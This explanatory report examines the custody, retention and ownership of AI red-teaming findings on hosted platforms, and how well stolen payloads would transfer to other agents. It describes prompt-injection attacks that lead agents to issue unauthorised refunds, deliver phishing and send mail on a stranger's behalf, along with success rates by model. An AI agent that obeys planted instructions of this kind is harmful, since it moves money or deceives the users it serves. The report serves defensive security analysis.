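# Who holds the vulnerability findings when AI red-teaming runs on third-party cloud platforms

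## What is a red-team finding against an AI agent, and who is involved in producing it?

AI red-teaming is the practice of attacking an AI system, with its owner's permission, to learn how it fails. Security teams borrowed the name from military exercises in which one side plays the enemy. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes how Microsoft's team imitates real attacks on a whole product, including its filters, databases and connected software, whereas a benchmark tests the model with a fixed set of questions.

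Companies can also rent this work as a hosted service, in which an outside vendor's platform generates attacks, sends them to the customer's system and records what happens. Each successful attack produces a finding, which is a record of how the attack made the AI system break its rules, with the evidence needed to repeat it. The deployer, the organisation that runs the system and orders the test, needs the finding to fix the system, but someone who stole it could use it to break in. Custody of a finding therefore matters. Custody here covers who stores the finding, who can read it, who may use it and who must delete it.

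An AI agent is a system that takes actions through tools as well as producing text. A tool is a software function that the model can call, such as a database lookup or a command to send an email. The running example is an invented retailer whose website has a support agent built on a large language model from a major AI company. The agent can issue refunds and read both orders and documents that customers upload, such as receipts.

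### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

In a jailbreak, a user gets a model to break its rules, typically to obtain content that its developer trained it to refuse. In a prompt injection, the model follows instructions from untrusted input as if they were legitimate. People often confuse the two. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) distinguishes them by the attacker's goal, and divides prompt injections by how the instructions reach the model. A direct injection arrives in the user's message and overrides the system prompt, the deployer's standing instructions to the model. An indirect injection sits in something the agent reads while working, such as a web page or an email.

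The retailer's case is hard to classify as a direct or indirect attack. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, describes the indirect attacker as a third party and the user as the frequent victim, but a shopper who uploads a doctored receipt is both user and attacker. *AI security testing*, a guide from the nonprofit security project OWASP AI Exchange, classifies attacks by the route the input takes, and lists text extracted from a user-supplied PDF as a case for indirect testing. The route is probably more useful to a tester, since a filter on the chat box may never check the text inside a file. It also seems to affect how often attacks work. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks and 3.77% of indirect ones in the company's own tests. These rates don't predict how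 often attackers will breach a live product.

Both routes exploit the same weakness. A language model receives the deployer's instructions, the user's message and the text of any document as one stream. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that the model has no built-in line between instruction and data because it only predicts the next token. The paper adds that once a model can call a tool, an injection can do as much damage as an attacker with direct access to that tool. A hidden instruction could make the retailer's agent pay out money, whereas a chatbot without tools would only give a bad answer.

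A close real-world parallel comes from Bunq, a digital bank. Vissers and Van hamme (2026), in *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, report that their security firm made a €0.02 transfer with instructions in the description field. When the account holder asked the bank's assistant a routine question about recent transactions, the assistant read the description along with everything else and delivered a phishing attack to the account holder.

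### How an automated test runs

An automated test has four steps: generate attacks, run them against the target, grade the responses, and report. An attacker model writes the attacks and a grader model judges whether they worked.

The deployer first has to describe the target. In Promptfoo, an open-source testing tool, a configuration file holds the target's address and login details, the policies the target should obey and the application's purpose (Promptfoo, *Architecture*). The tool then generates attacks by combining an input aimed at one kind of weakness with a strategy for delivering it, such as an encoding or a conversation spread over several turns. A single run produces several hundred of these inputs, according to Promptfoo's *Getting started*. Given a description of the retailer's agent as handling refunds, the attacker model would write documents meant to trigger one. Some testers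 explore the target first. Promptfoo (2025) advertises one that maps an agent's tools and capabilities and records what it finds.

During the run, the platform sends each attack to the agent and records the response. If an attack fails, the attacker model can use that attempt to write a better one, and this repeats until an attack succeeds or the attempts run out. OWASP AI Exchange advises testers to send attacks through the same filters, permissions and configuration as in production. Otherwise they test a different system from the one customers use.

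Automated grading is the weak step in producing a finding. In NVISO's *An introduction to automated LLM red teaming* (2026), the security consultancy used Promptfoo to test a small demonstration agent with three tools, which could fetch the weather, retrieve company documents and send email. Ordinary users were allowed only the weather tool, but the application relied on the model, not code, to enforce this. The automated grader marked 93.33% of the test cases as passed. A person reading the results then found a successful attack that the grader had missed, which lowered the pass rate to 86.66% and implies a set of 15 cases. The pass rate fell to 73.3% when the test used a strategy that refines its attacks over repeated attempts. NVISO had made the application vulnerable on purpose, so these rates are weak evidence about real agents. The missed attack is more informative, because it shows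 that a report nobody has reviewed can be wrong about whether an attack worked.

### The parts of a finding

Suppose that in the retailer's test the attacker model produces a file that looks like a delivery receipt. A person who opens it sees nothing odd, but the text the agent extracts includes an extra passage written to look like a message from the retailer. The agent responds by refunding an order long past its return date. The platform repeats the test 20 times, and the agent issues the refund in 6 of them. (The retailer and these numbers are invented.) The finding would contain roughly the following.

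| Field | In the refund finding | Whom it helps an attacker to reach |
|---|---|---|
| Payload: the part that does the harm when reused | The document with its hidden text | This agent, and others once the attacker changes the goal |
| Trace: the full log of the test | Prompts, responses and tool calls, failed attempts included | Mostly this agent, though the failures also show what the underlying model resists |
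| System prompt | The retailer's instructions, with its refund rules | This agent, and any built from the same template |
| Tool list | Names and inputs of the order and refund tools | This agent, and others on the same shop software |
| Target address | Where the agent accepts messages | This agent only |
| Credentials | The test account's login or access key | This agent only, plus anything else the key opens |
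| Severity | High, because money leaves without approval | Nobody directly, but in a large store it shows a thief what to read first |
| Suggested fix | Staff approval for refunds that follow an upload | This agent only, until the retailer applies the fix |

These fields don't have to be in one file. Promptfoo puts the address and login details in the configuration, while the finding lists the type of weakness, its severity, the attack vector and the steps to mitigate it. But anyone repeating the attack needs access to the agent, and so does a hosted platform that runs the test itself.

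The payload is the hardest field to mark. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) shows that the same sentence can be an attack or a legitimate request. A line in a document that says to send a finished report to some address is only content if the user asked for a summary, but it is a command if the user told the agent to carry out the document's instructions. The paper sorts injections along nine dimensions. A reader can judge some of these from the text alone, such as whether the injection needs decoding or takes effect only under a stated condition. Others depend on the user's task or the system, such as whether the deployer's policy treats the source as trusted. A thief could presumably reuse the hiding method and much of the phrasing against another retailer's agent, but would have to rework whatever relies on this retailer's refund rules and tool names.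 An attack found on one system is said to transfer if it also succeeds against another, and how often this happens has to be measured.

Records of findings vary widely in detail, judging by the forms outside researchers use to report AI flaws. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, compared 12 reporting systems, whose forms had between 7 and 53 fields. AI companies told them that fixing a flaw requires knowing the model, its version, the channel through which the reporter reached it and the location, but of these, most forms have a field only for the model's name. A platform's own record is probably fuller, since the platform set up the test and logged it. The model's name and version would also help a thief work out which other agents are worth attacking.

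### Who handles a finding

Besides the retailer, several companies may handle the refund finding. The platform vendor runs the hosted red-teaming service. The model developer trained the model inside the agent and may never hear of the test unless someone starts a coordinated disclosure, which means telling those who can fix a flaw before telling the public.

Subprocessors, the further companies to which a platform vendor passes customer data, are easier to overlook. The most likely one is the company that hosts the attacker and grader models. Strands Agents' *Red teaming quickstart* describes a toolkit that testers install themselves rather than a hosted platform, but the data takes a similar path. By default, the toolkit uses a Claude model on Bedrock, Amazon's model-hosting service, to write and judge all the attacks, so working payloads would pass through Bedrock. Some hosts offer zero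 data retention, a promise not to store prompts or responses after answering a request. Buyers should expect a specific answer on whether outside model providers receive their data, according to Help Net Security's *Picking an AI red teaming vendor is getting harder*, which summarises OWASP's *Vendor Evaluation Criteria for AI Red Teaming Providers & Tooling*.

One company can fill two of these roles. OpenAI offers enterprise customers a managed service for testing applications and agents, according to its *Red teaming* page. If the retailer's agent ran on an OpenAI model and the retailer bought that service, OpenAI would be both the model developer and the platform vendor.

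The OWASP criteria treat human verification of severe findings as a core expectation. Bullwinkel and colleagues found grader models less reliable in specialised fields such as medicine and cybersecurity, and turned to human experts there. Human testers may work for the vendor, the deployer or neither. Heaton (2026), in *Your chatbot can email people on your behalf. Who checked that?*, recounts how Inti De Ceukelaire of Intigriti, a bug-bounty company, spent a few weekends on customer-service chatbots and earned over $50,000 in rewards without running an automated scanner. One flaw let a stranger use a feature for emailing chat transcripts to send phishing mail from the address of the company using the chatbot. Anyone who verifies such a finding has to see how the attack works.

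### How a finding differs from a software bug

Bullwinkel and colleagues write that conventional security flaws are usually reproducible, explainable and easy to grade for severity, whereas people can disagree about what counts as harmful content. The refund finding is easier to grade than harmful content because a refund has a monetary value. But like other AI failures, it is harder to reproduce and explain than a conventional bug.

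The same document produced a refund in 6 runs out of 20. Because results can vary between runs, OWASP AI Exchange asks testers to report a reproduction rate instead of a single pass or fail. Even a modest rate matters, because an attacker can try again. If each attempt has a 30% chance of success and attempts are independent, the chance of getting at least one refund from three uploads is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. Well-defended models have a far lower success rate per attempt, but repeated attempts still raise the attacker's chance. Anthropic's July 2026 figures, quoted in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), put an attacker's chance of success against Claude Opus 5 at 0.2% on one attempt and 2.0% within 15.

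The cause may also be in the foundation model, which the retailer cannot retrain. NIST points out that a weakness in one foundation model can affect a wide range of applications built on it. The retailer can rewrite its system prompt, remove a tool or switch to another model. Switching may help a good deal, since on the same benchmark, attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded within 15 attempts 20.0% of the time, ten times the rate for Opus 5. A new version from the developer can also make an old finding stop working, even if the retailer changes nothing.

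Fixes tend to lower the success rate without bringing it to zero. When Anthropic added safeguards around Claude Opus 4.5, an earlier model, in its browser agent, the success rate of an attacker with 100 attempts per environment fell from 8.0% to 1.4%. But The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports a test in which no attack got through in 129 browser scenarios.

Blocking the recorded document does little to fix the vulnerability, because an attacker can revise the injection. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested seven agents on 1,024 tasks, first with injections exactly as recorded and then with an attacker that could revise them over up to 64 attempts. The recorded versions succeeded on 0.49% to 4.00% of tasks. With revision, the rate rose to 30.66% against Claude Sonnet 5, the most resistant of the seven, and to 95.41% against the weakest. Attacks that had to change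 something in the application, such as by issuing a refund, succeeded less often, at 7.90% against Sonnet 5. The low rates for recorded versions also suggest that a thief would gain little from using a stolen payload word for word, at least against agents other than the one it beat. The payload may be more useful as a starting point for revision.

The retailer can enforce the return rule more firmly by writing it into ordinary code, so that the refund tool rejects any order past its return date, whatever call the model makes. David C recommends deterministic safeguards like this, and a few lines of code would also add the permission check missing from NVISO's demonstration. Part of the refund finding is therefore an ordinary software bug with a simple fix. However, the fix does not remove the injection. The same document might still cause the agent to refund an order that is within its return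 date but does not qualify, or to reveal private order details, so the payload can remain useful to an attacker after the retailer has marked the finding as resolved.

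## What do the cloud platforms collect, where does it go and how long is it kept?

If the refund payload stays useful after the retailer has fixed the flaw, it matters how many copies exist and who has them. Promptfoo, the tool in NVISO's demonstration, is a good example because its documentation describes what Promptfoo's servers receive at each step. It is available as a free program that runs on the customer's machine, a hosted service and an on-premises edition. More companies may soon depend on it, since OpenAI (2026) is winding down its own hosted product for evaluating AI systems and recommends Promptfoo as the replacement.

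### What Promptfoo's servers receive

According to Promptfoo's *Data Handling and Privacy*, the customer's own machine sends each attack directly to the target. But if the customer hasn't set up an OpenAI key or login, Promptfoo provides the attacker and grader models, so the data for generation and grading leaves the machine.

For generation, the server receives the description of the application's purpose, the settings for each type of attack and the user's email address. It also receives whatever the customer enters in the forms for setting up and testing the target, which can include the target's address, sample requests and login headers. The retailer would send a few sentences about orders and refunds, the address of the support agent and possibly the test account's access key. Keys that stay in the machine's environment variables, where programs read their settings, don't go to the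 server. Promptfoo warns customers not to type real secrets into the forms.

Grading sends more sensitive material. For each attack, the server receives the prompt sent to the target, the target's response and the criteria for judging it. If the attack succeeded, these are the payload, the proof that it worked and the rule it broke. The hosted grader also produces the verdict, so the server has enough information to tell successful attacks from failures. Most of a finding therefore reaches Promptfoo even if the customer never opens a hosted report.

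Multi-turn attacks can send more data. According to Promptfoo's *Security Policy*, a hosted attacker may need the conversation history or the target's responses to write its next message. The policy also lists the data that the hosted features may receive as a group, including traces, datasets, request headers and access tokens that users have typed into forms. No single feature necessarily receives all of it, but together they can receive nearly every field of the refund finding. The system prompt is the field most likely to be missing, because the server would receive it only if the retailer pasted it into the configuration or an attack got the agent to reveal it.

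Promptfoo also has a command that plants instructions in documents, much like the attack on the retailer. The command always sends the complete document and the attacker's goal to Promptfoo's servers, even when the customer has configured its own key. A retailer that tested with real receipts instead of invented ones would send Promptfoo its shoppers' names and addresses along with the attack.

Promptfoo's documentation lists what hosted generation and grading receive but gives no retention period for either. Under the security policy, the documentation for each cloud feature should explain whether the feature stores content or only processes it in passing, but the data-handling guide doesn't do so for these two. The servers may keep almost nothing, but a buyer would have to ask Promptfoo or look for an answer in the audit reports it provides on request.

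Promptfoo users can turn a set of results into a web link, which works for two weeks according to Promptfoo's *Sharing*. A shared report may include the prompts, outputs, traces and configuration needed to reproduce the result, so pasting one link into a chat channel can share a complete finding.

### What changes with the customer's own model key

A customer that supplies its own OpenAI key moves generation and grading to its own OpenAI account. Promptfoo's servers then usually receive only telemetry, such as which commands and attack types the customer ran, without the prompts or responses. The customer can also choose another grader, such as a Claude model from Anthropic. In each case, the prompts and responses still go to an outside company, under a different contract. With an OpenAI key, they stay within the same corporate group as Promptfoo, which is now part of OpenAI, according to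 DEV.co.

Fluid Attacks, a company that tests software for security flaws, uses OpenAI as a model host. Its customers mostly want conventional testing, so its case is only a partial guide to AI red-teaming. In *Subprocessor OpenAI* (2026), the company tells customers that it sends OpenAI text, source code and information about vulnerabilities when a request calls for it. It has switched off response storage, so OpenAI keeps no history retrievable through the service. OpenAI may still hold the requests in its safety logs for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it. A retailer using its own key would probably get similar terms unless it had arranged zero data retention.

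Promptfoo reserves a long list of attacks for its own hosted models, so they can't run on the customer's key. These include indirect prompt injection, a set of tests for e-commerce, and tests of whether one user can reach another user's data. It also reserves all the tests for harmful content and bias, and at least nine strategies for delivering an attack, five of them from the tool's jailbreak family. Promptfoo calls one group "unaligned harmful content" in its guide to usage limits, which suggests part of the reason is that an ordinary commercial model may refuse to write such attacks.

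The retailer therefore has to trade privacy against test coverage. It can turn off hosted generation with a setting, but it then loses the built-in test for indirect prompt injection, the one most likely to find the refund flaw. Its staff could write the attacks themselves or have another model write them, but that takes time and skill, which a company that rents a testing service may be short of.

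The setting also leaves telemetry, sharing, cloud syncing and some of the setup forms running. A customer who turns off telemetry still sends a record of that choice, which may include an email address. If a feature sent data to Promptfoo's servers despite an opt-out, the company would usually treat this as a privacy or product bug rather than handle it as a security vulnerability. For strict isolation, Promptfoo's *Frequently asked questions* recommends blocking outgoing traffic at the network level or buying the on-premises edition.

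### What the on-premises edition keeps inside

The hosted enterprise service runs on infrastructure that Promptfoo manages. The on-premises edition runs in the customer's data centre or its own cloud account. Its dedicated runner carries out the scans from inside the customer's network, and it can run every type of attack on models that the customer hosts. With this edition, the retailer would regain the indirect-injection test without sending its results to Promptfoo. According to the data-handling guide, the edition can work with no outside connection.

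That promise covers only the testing platform. If the retailer's support agent runs on a model hosted by the model's developer, that developer still receives each attack payload and produces the reply. Self-hosting the testing platform therefore keeps copies from the platform vendor and its subprocessors, but not from the model developer. To avoid any outside copy, the deployer would also have to host the agent's model, which developers of closed commercial models don't normally allow.

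Deployers can easily forget the copies they hold themselves. The free version of Promptfoo keeps logs, caches, traces and reports under the tester's account on the local machine, and may store credentials there if the tester has pasted them into a configuration. The enterprise editions connect to issue trackers and security-monitoring systems. Once someone files the refund finding as a ticket, anyone with access to the ticket may be able to read the payload, and deleting the original report does not delete the ticket. The retailer's support agent probably has its own logs too.

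With the on-premises edition, the deployer takes over most of the work of managing the findings, including access rights, backups and deletion. A bank with a large security team may do this better than a vendor, but a small retailer may well do it worse, and findings on its badly protected server could be easier to steal than those in a well-run cloud service.

### How other vendors handle the same data

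Palo Alto Networks, a large security company, includes red teaming in a product called Prisma AIRS. Before the attacks begin, an agent profiles the target. Palo Alto Networks' *Prisma AIRS* lists the target's tools, banned words and system configuration among the details the agent gathers. The platform can therefore collect information about a target that the customer never entered, and anyone who stole a list of banned words would learn what a filter looks for. Customers can also open a channel from the platform into a private network, and Palo Alto Networks' *New Features* (2026) describes a console that shows the name and internet address of each machine running the channel. Individual reports show the attack prompts and the model's responses.

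Palo Alto Networks' *Privacy Datasheet Prisma AIRS* (2025) allows the company to keep malicious inputs and outputs for up to ten years, even after the subscription ends, but benign ones for only 14 days. The same periods cover red teaming and two other products, one of which screens live traffic. Red-team attacks are malicious by design, so the ten-year limit seems to apply to them too, although it makes most sense for live traffic, where records of real attacks help a security company recognise new ones. If it does apply, the company could still hold the refund payload after the agent and its underlying model are no longer in use and the retailer's contract has ended.

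Support staff, product developers and threat researchers at Palo Alto Networks may have access to the data, as may its threat-hunting teams if the customer has bought that service. The company records and audits all access. Palo Alto Networks' *AI Red Teaming* advertises a single-tenant deployment, in which each customer has separate computing resources and data. This guards against a fault that shows one customer's findings to another, but it doesn't limit what the vendor's staff can read. Promptfoo's *Responsible Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* treats that kind of fault as critical in its own cloud service.

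The deletion rights in the datasheet apply to personal data. A person whose data appears in a test can ask Palo Alto Networks to delete it, though the company may redirect the request to the customer. The hidden text in the retailer's receipt identifies nobody, so this right may not cover it. The customer can retrieve everything the red-teaming product has stored, which helps with moving to another vendor but doesn't delete the first vendor's copy. Google Cloud, in the United States, is the only subprocessor listed for red teaming. Since the list concerns personal data, it may not show whether another company hosts the attacker model.

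Exports spread the findings further. Security staff can download detailed results as data files, and executives can get a PDF, complete with tables of attacks, for emails and board presentations. The vendor's deletion schedule has no effect on those copies. Another feature could help with cleaning up. Every request from the platform carries an identifier, so that the customer can separate test traffic from real traffic with a single query. Palo Alto Networks offers this for audits and for cutting false alarms, but the retailer could use the same query to find and delete attack text in its own logs. (A thief who got into those logs could use it too.)

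Cisco's AI Defense shows customers how a model responded to each threat type and attack technique, according to Cisco's documentation. In its FAQ, Cisco says that AI Defense stores no personal data but logs an event with relevant details when a prompt or response breaks a rule. Like Palo Alto Networks' deletion rights, this assurance does little to protect a payload that contains no personal data. Cisco's contract terms leave data handling to separate disclosure documents, which are replacing its older privacy data sheets, according to Cisco's guide to the change. A buyer would need those documents to learn the retention period.

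Cisco's *AI Security Everywhere* announced that customers can also run the software in their own cloud accounts or on-premises. The hybrid-deployment guide in Cisco's *AI Defense User Guide* has a chapter on setting up validation, Cisco's name for red teaming, with models on Amazon's Bedrock service. *Robust Red Teaming for Your Entire AI Stack*, from the smaller vendor Aim Security, likewise advertises both a cloud service and a fully on-premises version for sensitive applications.

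HackerOne is a related case because language models now process the vulnerability reports it stores. It is best known for bug bounties, in which companies reward outside researchers for reporting flaws. HackerOne's *Hai Security & Trust* describes an AI agent, Hai, that summarises reports and looks up how a customer handled similar ones. Hai can retrieve only what the person asking has permission to see. HackerOne calls the underlying models stateless, meaning that they retain nothing after answering, and pledges not to train models on customers' reports. But the platform stores the questions, the answers and an audit log so that authorised users can look at them later.

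HackerOne also says that inference happens entirely within its own infrastructure and that it reaches models from Anthropic and Amazon through Bedrock. Its "infrastructure" therefore presumably includes a service that Amazon operates. A customer's administrator can switch Hai off for the customer's own staff, but HackerOne's analysts still use it to sort and assess that customer's incoming reports, so those reports still reach the models.

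The table compares the vendors. "Not stated" means that the product documents described above give no answer, though a signed contract might.

| Vendor | Hosting options | Stored fields | Retention period | Subprocessors | Deletion rights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promptfoo | Local program, vendor's cloud or on-premises | Cloud reports may hold prompts, outputs, traces and configuration | Two weeks for shared links; not stated for hosted generation and grading | Not stated for hosted models | Not stated |
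| Palo Alto Networks, Prisma AIRS | Vendor's cloud, single-tenant, with channels into private networks | Attack prompts, responses and administrators' IDs | Up to 10 years for malicious content, 14 days for benign | Google Cloud (US) | Individuals can request deletion of personal data; not stated for payloads |
| Cisco, AI Defense | Vendor's cloud, customer's cloud or on-premises | Test results by threat type and technique | In separate disclosure documents | In separate disclosure documents | In separate disclosure documents |
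| Aim Security | Vendor's cloud or on-premises | Findings and pass/fail results | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| HackerOne, Hai (adjacent case) | Vendor's cloud | Vulnerability reports, questions, answers and audit logs | Under HackerOne's standard policies | Amazon's Bedrock, with models from Anthropic and Amazon | Under HackerOne's standard policies |

When a vendor gives no retention period, the cautious assumption is that the data stays until somebody deletes it. According to an older version of its documentation, Langfuse, a tool for recording and evaluating what AI applications do, stored traces indefinitely by default. A project's owner could set a limit, and the software then permanently deleted older records every night. Langfuse isn't a red-teaming platform, but its traces hold much the same content as a red-team log. A short retention period also has a drawback, since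 the retailer needs the payload to check that a fix still works after the next model update.

### Who owns a finding and the data derived from it

A finding contains material from several companies. In the retailer's case, the vendor's attacker model wrote the document, the retailer wrote the system prompt, and a third company trained the model that replied. The customer doesn't necessarily own the payload. Cisco's terms for AI Defense, for example, class the attack prompts as Cisco's content and restrict how customers may use the prompts and the related reports. A retailer bound by those terms would have to check the contract before sending a working payload to its model developer, or to a second testing company to confirm that a fix works.

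Customers are in a somewhat better position if the tests run on their own OpenAI key, because OpenAI's business agreement lets them keep ownership of their input. In grading, that input contains both the payload and the agent's reply. However, OpenAI could still hold a copy in a safety log for 30 days, even though the customer owns the text.

A vendor could derive new data from a customer's results, such as statistics about which attacks succeed most often, or new test cases. Whether it may keep this derived data depends heavily on how the contract defines it. Two contracts from companies that make tools for programmers, again an adjacent case, define such data differently. Cognition's *Enterprise Terms of Service* define usage data as anonymised or aggregated information that includes none of the customer's data or confidential information. Astral's terms define derivative data as anything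 derived from the customer's use of the platform, once Astral has aggregated or anonymised it, and don't exclude the customer's data or confidential information.

If a red-teaming vendor adopted Cognition's definition of usage data, the wording of a successful attack would be excluded, provided the contract counted findings as the customer's data or as confidential. Astral's definition might include it. A contract can also describe the permitted uses of data loosely. Under Langfuse's *Terms and Conditions*, customers own their data and the company uses it only to deliver and improve the product. A red-teaming vendor with those terms could add one customer's successful attack to the library it runs against all its other customers' systems, and count that as improving the product.

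Anonymising the data would not solve this problem, because a payload can be dangerous without identifying anyone. If the vendor removed the retailer's name, the order number and the target address from the refund document, the hiding method and most of the phrasing would remain. A clause that lets the vendor use de-identified data freely would therefore let it keep the part of the finding most useful against other agents.

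Promptfoo's consumer *Privacy Notice* (2026) has a clause of this kind. It allows the company to use de-identified information for any purpose, and to disclose personal information in a merger or sale, both to the eventual successor and to prospective buyers still examining the company. The notice expressly excludes information that Promptfoo processes for business customers, at their direction. The retailer's rights would come from its own agreement with Promptfoo, which could be stricter than the consumer notice or could not cover a sale at all.

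If a business agreement copied the consumer notice, a prospective buyer of the platform could read customers' findings before the sale closed, even if it later fell through. The buyer might be a model developer, or a security company that also works for the retailer's competitors. To guard against this, the platform could keep payloads out of the material that buyers examine, and give customers time to export and delete their findings before a new owner takes over. When Langfuse changes its terms, it similarly gives customers 30 days' notice and a refund if they leave.

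### When a court orders a company to keep data

A court can override a deletion promise, even in a lawsuit unrelated to the customer. The best-documented example is a related case about OpenAI's chat logs, in which news organisations including the New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement. According to MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025), they suspected that the chats users deleted might contain a disproportionate share of the evidence.

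In January 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang turned down a request that OpenAI be made to preserve all its logs. Wang (2025) recalls in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation* that she asked OpenAI at the time whether it could separate or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted. OpenAI opposed having to preserve everything, citing its users' wishes and privacy laws around the world. By May the company still hadn't told the court that it would preserve the deleted chats without an order, and the news organisations had argued that there were a significant number of them. On 13 May Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve and segregate all the output logs that it would otherwise delete from then on, even if a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law might require it.

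OpenAI challenged the order, but Wang declined to reconsider it a few days later. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025), the district judge, Sidney Stein, also refused to lift it on 26 June and found it permissible to infer that some users would delete chats because they had used them to infringe copyright.

A negotiated agreement ended the order. Maatman, Donoho and Ryan's *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies* reports that the court approved the agreement on 9 October 2025 and that the general duty to preserve chats ended as of 26 September, about four and a half months after it began. OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already set aside, except those from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, and to continue preserving output from certain listed accounts.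 Engadget's *OpenAI no longer has to preserve all of its ChatGPT data* is therefore right about new chats, but OpenAI still had to keep a chat that an American user had deleted in June.

An order like this could cover red-team findings held by a subprocessor. Wang's order covered all output logs, including those of business customers. Depending on the product and the contract, it could have applied to attacks that a testing company had an OpenAI model write or grade that summer. Fluid Attacks' 30-day figure has an exception for longer periods required by law, which would include a preservation order. The retailer would not be a party to the lawsuit and might never learn that a copy of its finding still existed.

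Zero data retention gives better protection than a short deletion period, because a host that stores nothing has no log to preserve. That protection depends on the host keeping its promise, and thieves have already taken prompts labelled zero-retention. The customer's location may also matter. The October agreement exempted data from Europe, but Palo Alto Networks processes red-teaming data in the United States, and it is unclear how a court would treat a European retailer's findings on an American server.

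Maatman and colleagues, who advise companies on litigation, recommend building systems that can pause deletion for particular users, regions or products, so that a company can offer a court a narrower alternative to keeping everything. On a red-teaming platform, this could confine a dispute about one customer's agent to that customer's findings. The OpenAI case is only one example, and red-team findings would have been of little use to its plaintiffs, who wanted evidence of copying. Someone suing the retailer over harm its agent caused would have a much stronger reason to ask for them, because a dated finding could show that the retailer knew about the flaw. In that case, the court could order the retailer to preserve its own copies too, so using an on-premises platform would make no difference.

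## What does an attacker gain when many customers' findings sit in one place?

An attacker who broke into the platform vendor's store might get every customer's findings, while one who broke into the retailer's own server would get only that company's. The larger collection offers payloads that work on many systems, a record of each customer's weaknesses, and any credentials that customers left with their findings. The value of the payloads depends on how often they transfer to other systems. The measurements of transfer come from public competitions and laboratory tests, where contestants and researchers wrote the attacks, so they are only indirect evidence about payloads stolen from a vendor.

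### How often a payload works on other systems

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), by Andy Zou and colleagues at the security company Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute, describes a month-long public contest held in spring 2025. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get agents to break their rules, and more than 62,000 attempts succeeded. The agents ran on 22 models in 44 simulated deployments. The organisers then tried attacks that had beaten one model on the others. In *Current State of AI Agent Security*, a talk about the contest, Zou (2025) says that 15–50% of attacks transferred.

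Attacks that had succeeded against robust models transferred best, and models from the same developer tended to be vulnerable to the same attacks. Some attacks were templates that a thief could reuse by replacing only the harmful request. One template worked for 58% of the tested behaviours on Gemini 1.5 Flash and 33% on Llama 3.3 70B.

Gray Swan's next contest covered only indirect prompt injection and also required attackers to keep the agent's final reply from revealing the attack. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports about 272,000 attempts by 464 people against 13 models, of which 8,648 succeeded. The researchers reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on those models and two more. The attacks worked 2.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 and 53% of the time against Qwen3 VL 235B, an open-weight model. The 44 attacks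 that had originally succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked 44–81% of the time on each of the other models, but none of the attacks that had succeeded against Qwen worked on Opus. A thief could therefore gain more from one finding against a well-defended agent than from dozens against weak ones.

These rates may be somewhat high, because contestants could adapt an attack that worked on one model for use on another, and because the rerun included each attack's original target. The rerun used only successful attacks, which makes it a better guide to what a thief could do with a vendor's findings, since those are also attacks that worked.

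Attacks transferred even more often in some later laboratory tests. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026), selected web pages tuned to attack one small model compromised agents built on two others 84–95% of the time, compared with 97–98% for agents built on the original model. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) tested attacks hidden in skills, the packages of instructions that agents load for particular tasks. The attacks succeeded 79–97% of the time on two models, including GPT-5.5, that the researchers hadn't used to develop them.

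The evidence closest to the refund agent suggests the opposite. *APort Vault* (Uchibeke, 2026) took attacks that people had written against a simulated bank's payment agent for a prize contest and replayed them on 14 models. In the versions where the agent was allowed to pay only approved recipients, 73 of 2,809 attacks got at least one model to pay somebody else, and none beat more than five models. The 2,809 include all the attacks that never worked, so the low total is weak evidence about a store of successful ones. Of the 73 successful attacks, 40 beat more than one model, so a stolen payment attack might have a reasonable chance of working on at least one other model but a poor chance on any particular one.

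Differences between models may explain part of this range. *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) found that a jailbreak transfers better if it works strongly on the first model and if the two models represent text in similar ways. Jailbreaks are an adjacent case, but the finding is consistent with the contest result about models from the same developer and with *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, in which injections tuned on two small open models failed to transfer to GPT-5. In the survey *SoK* (2026), the jailbreak method that transferred best succeeded about 43% of the time on average.

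Payloads also lose value with age. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that attacks from the Gray Swan contests now succeed less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models and some Claude models. If a vendor kept payloads for ten years, most of the old ones would probably be useless against an agent on a new model. They could still work against customers who hadn't upgraded, but a thief would need to know which customers those were.

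### The map and the credentials

An outsider often can't tell which model runs an agent, although the model greatly affects an attack's chance of success. In the benchmark figures quoted by Schneier on Security, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 43.9% of the time against GPT-5.6 Luna, about 22 times the rate for Claude Opus 5. A thief who could sort 200 customers by model would start with the ones using Luna.

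The findings would also show which customers rely on the model alone to enforce their rules. In Uchibeke's payment tests, models with no other check paid an unapproved recipient in 140 of 76,842 runs. Adding a check in ordinary code between the model and the payment tool reduced this to zero in 69,297 runs, while still allowing more than 25,000 permitted payments. Uchibeke's company sells such a check, but the result is unsurprising for a rule enforced in code. If the suggested fix in the refund finding is such a check, a thief can infer that the retailer didn't have one when it was tested.

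A finding also saves an attacker much of the work of studying the target. Dziemian and colleagues let contestants read the conversation that preceded the injection and told them which tool call to aim for. They point out that a real attacker would have to learn such details separately. An attacker who had the retailer's finding would get them from its trace and tool list.

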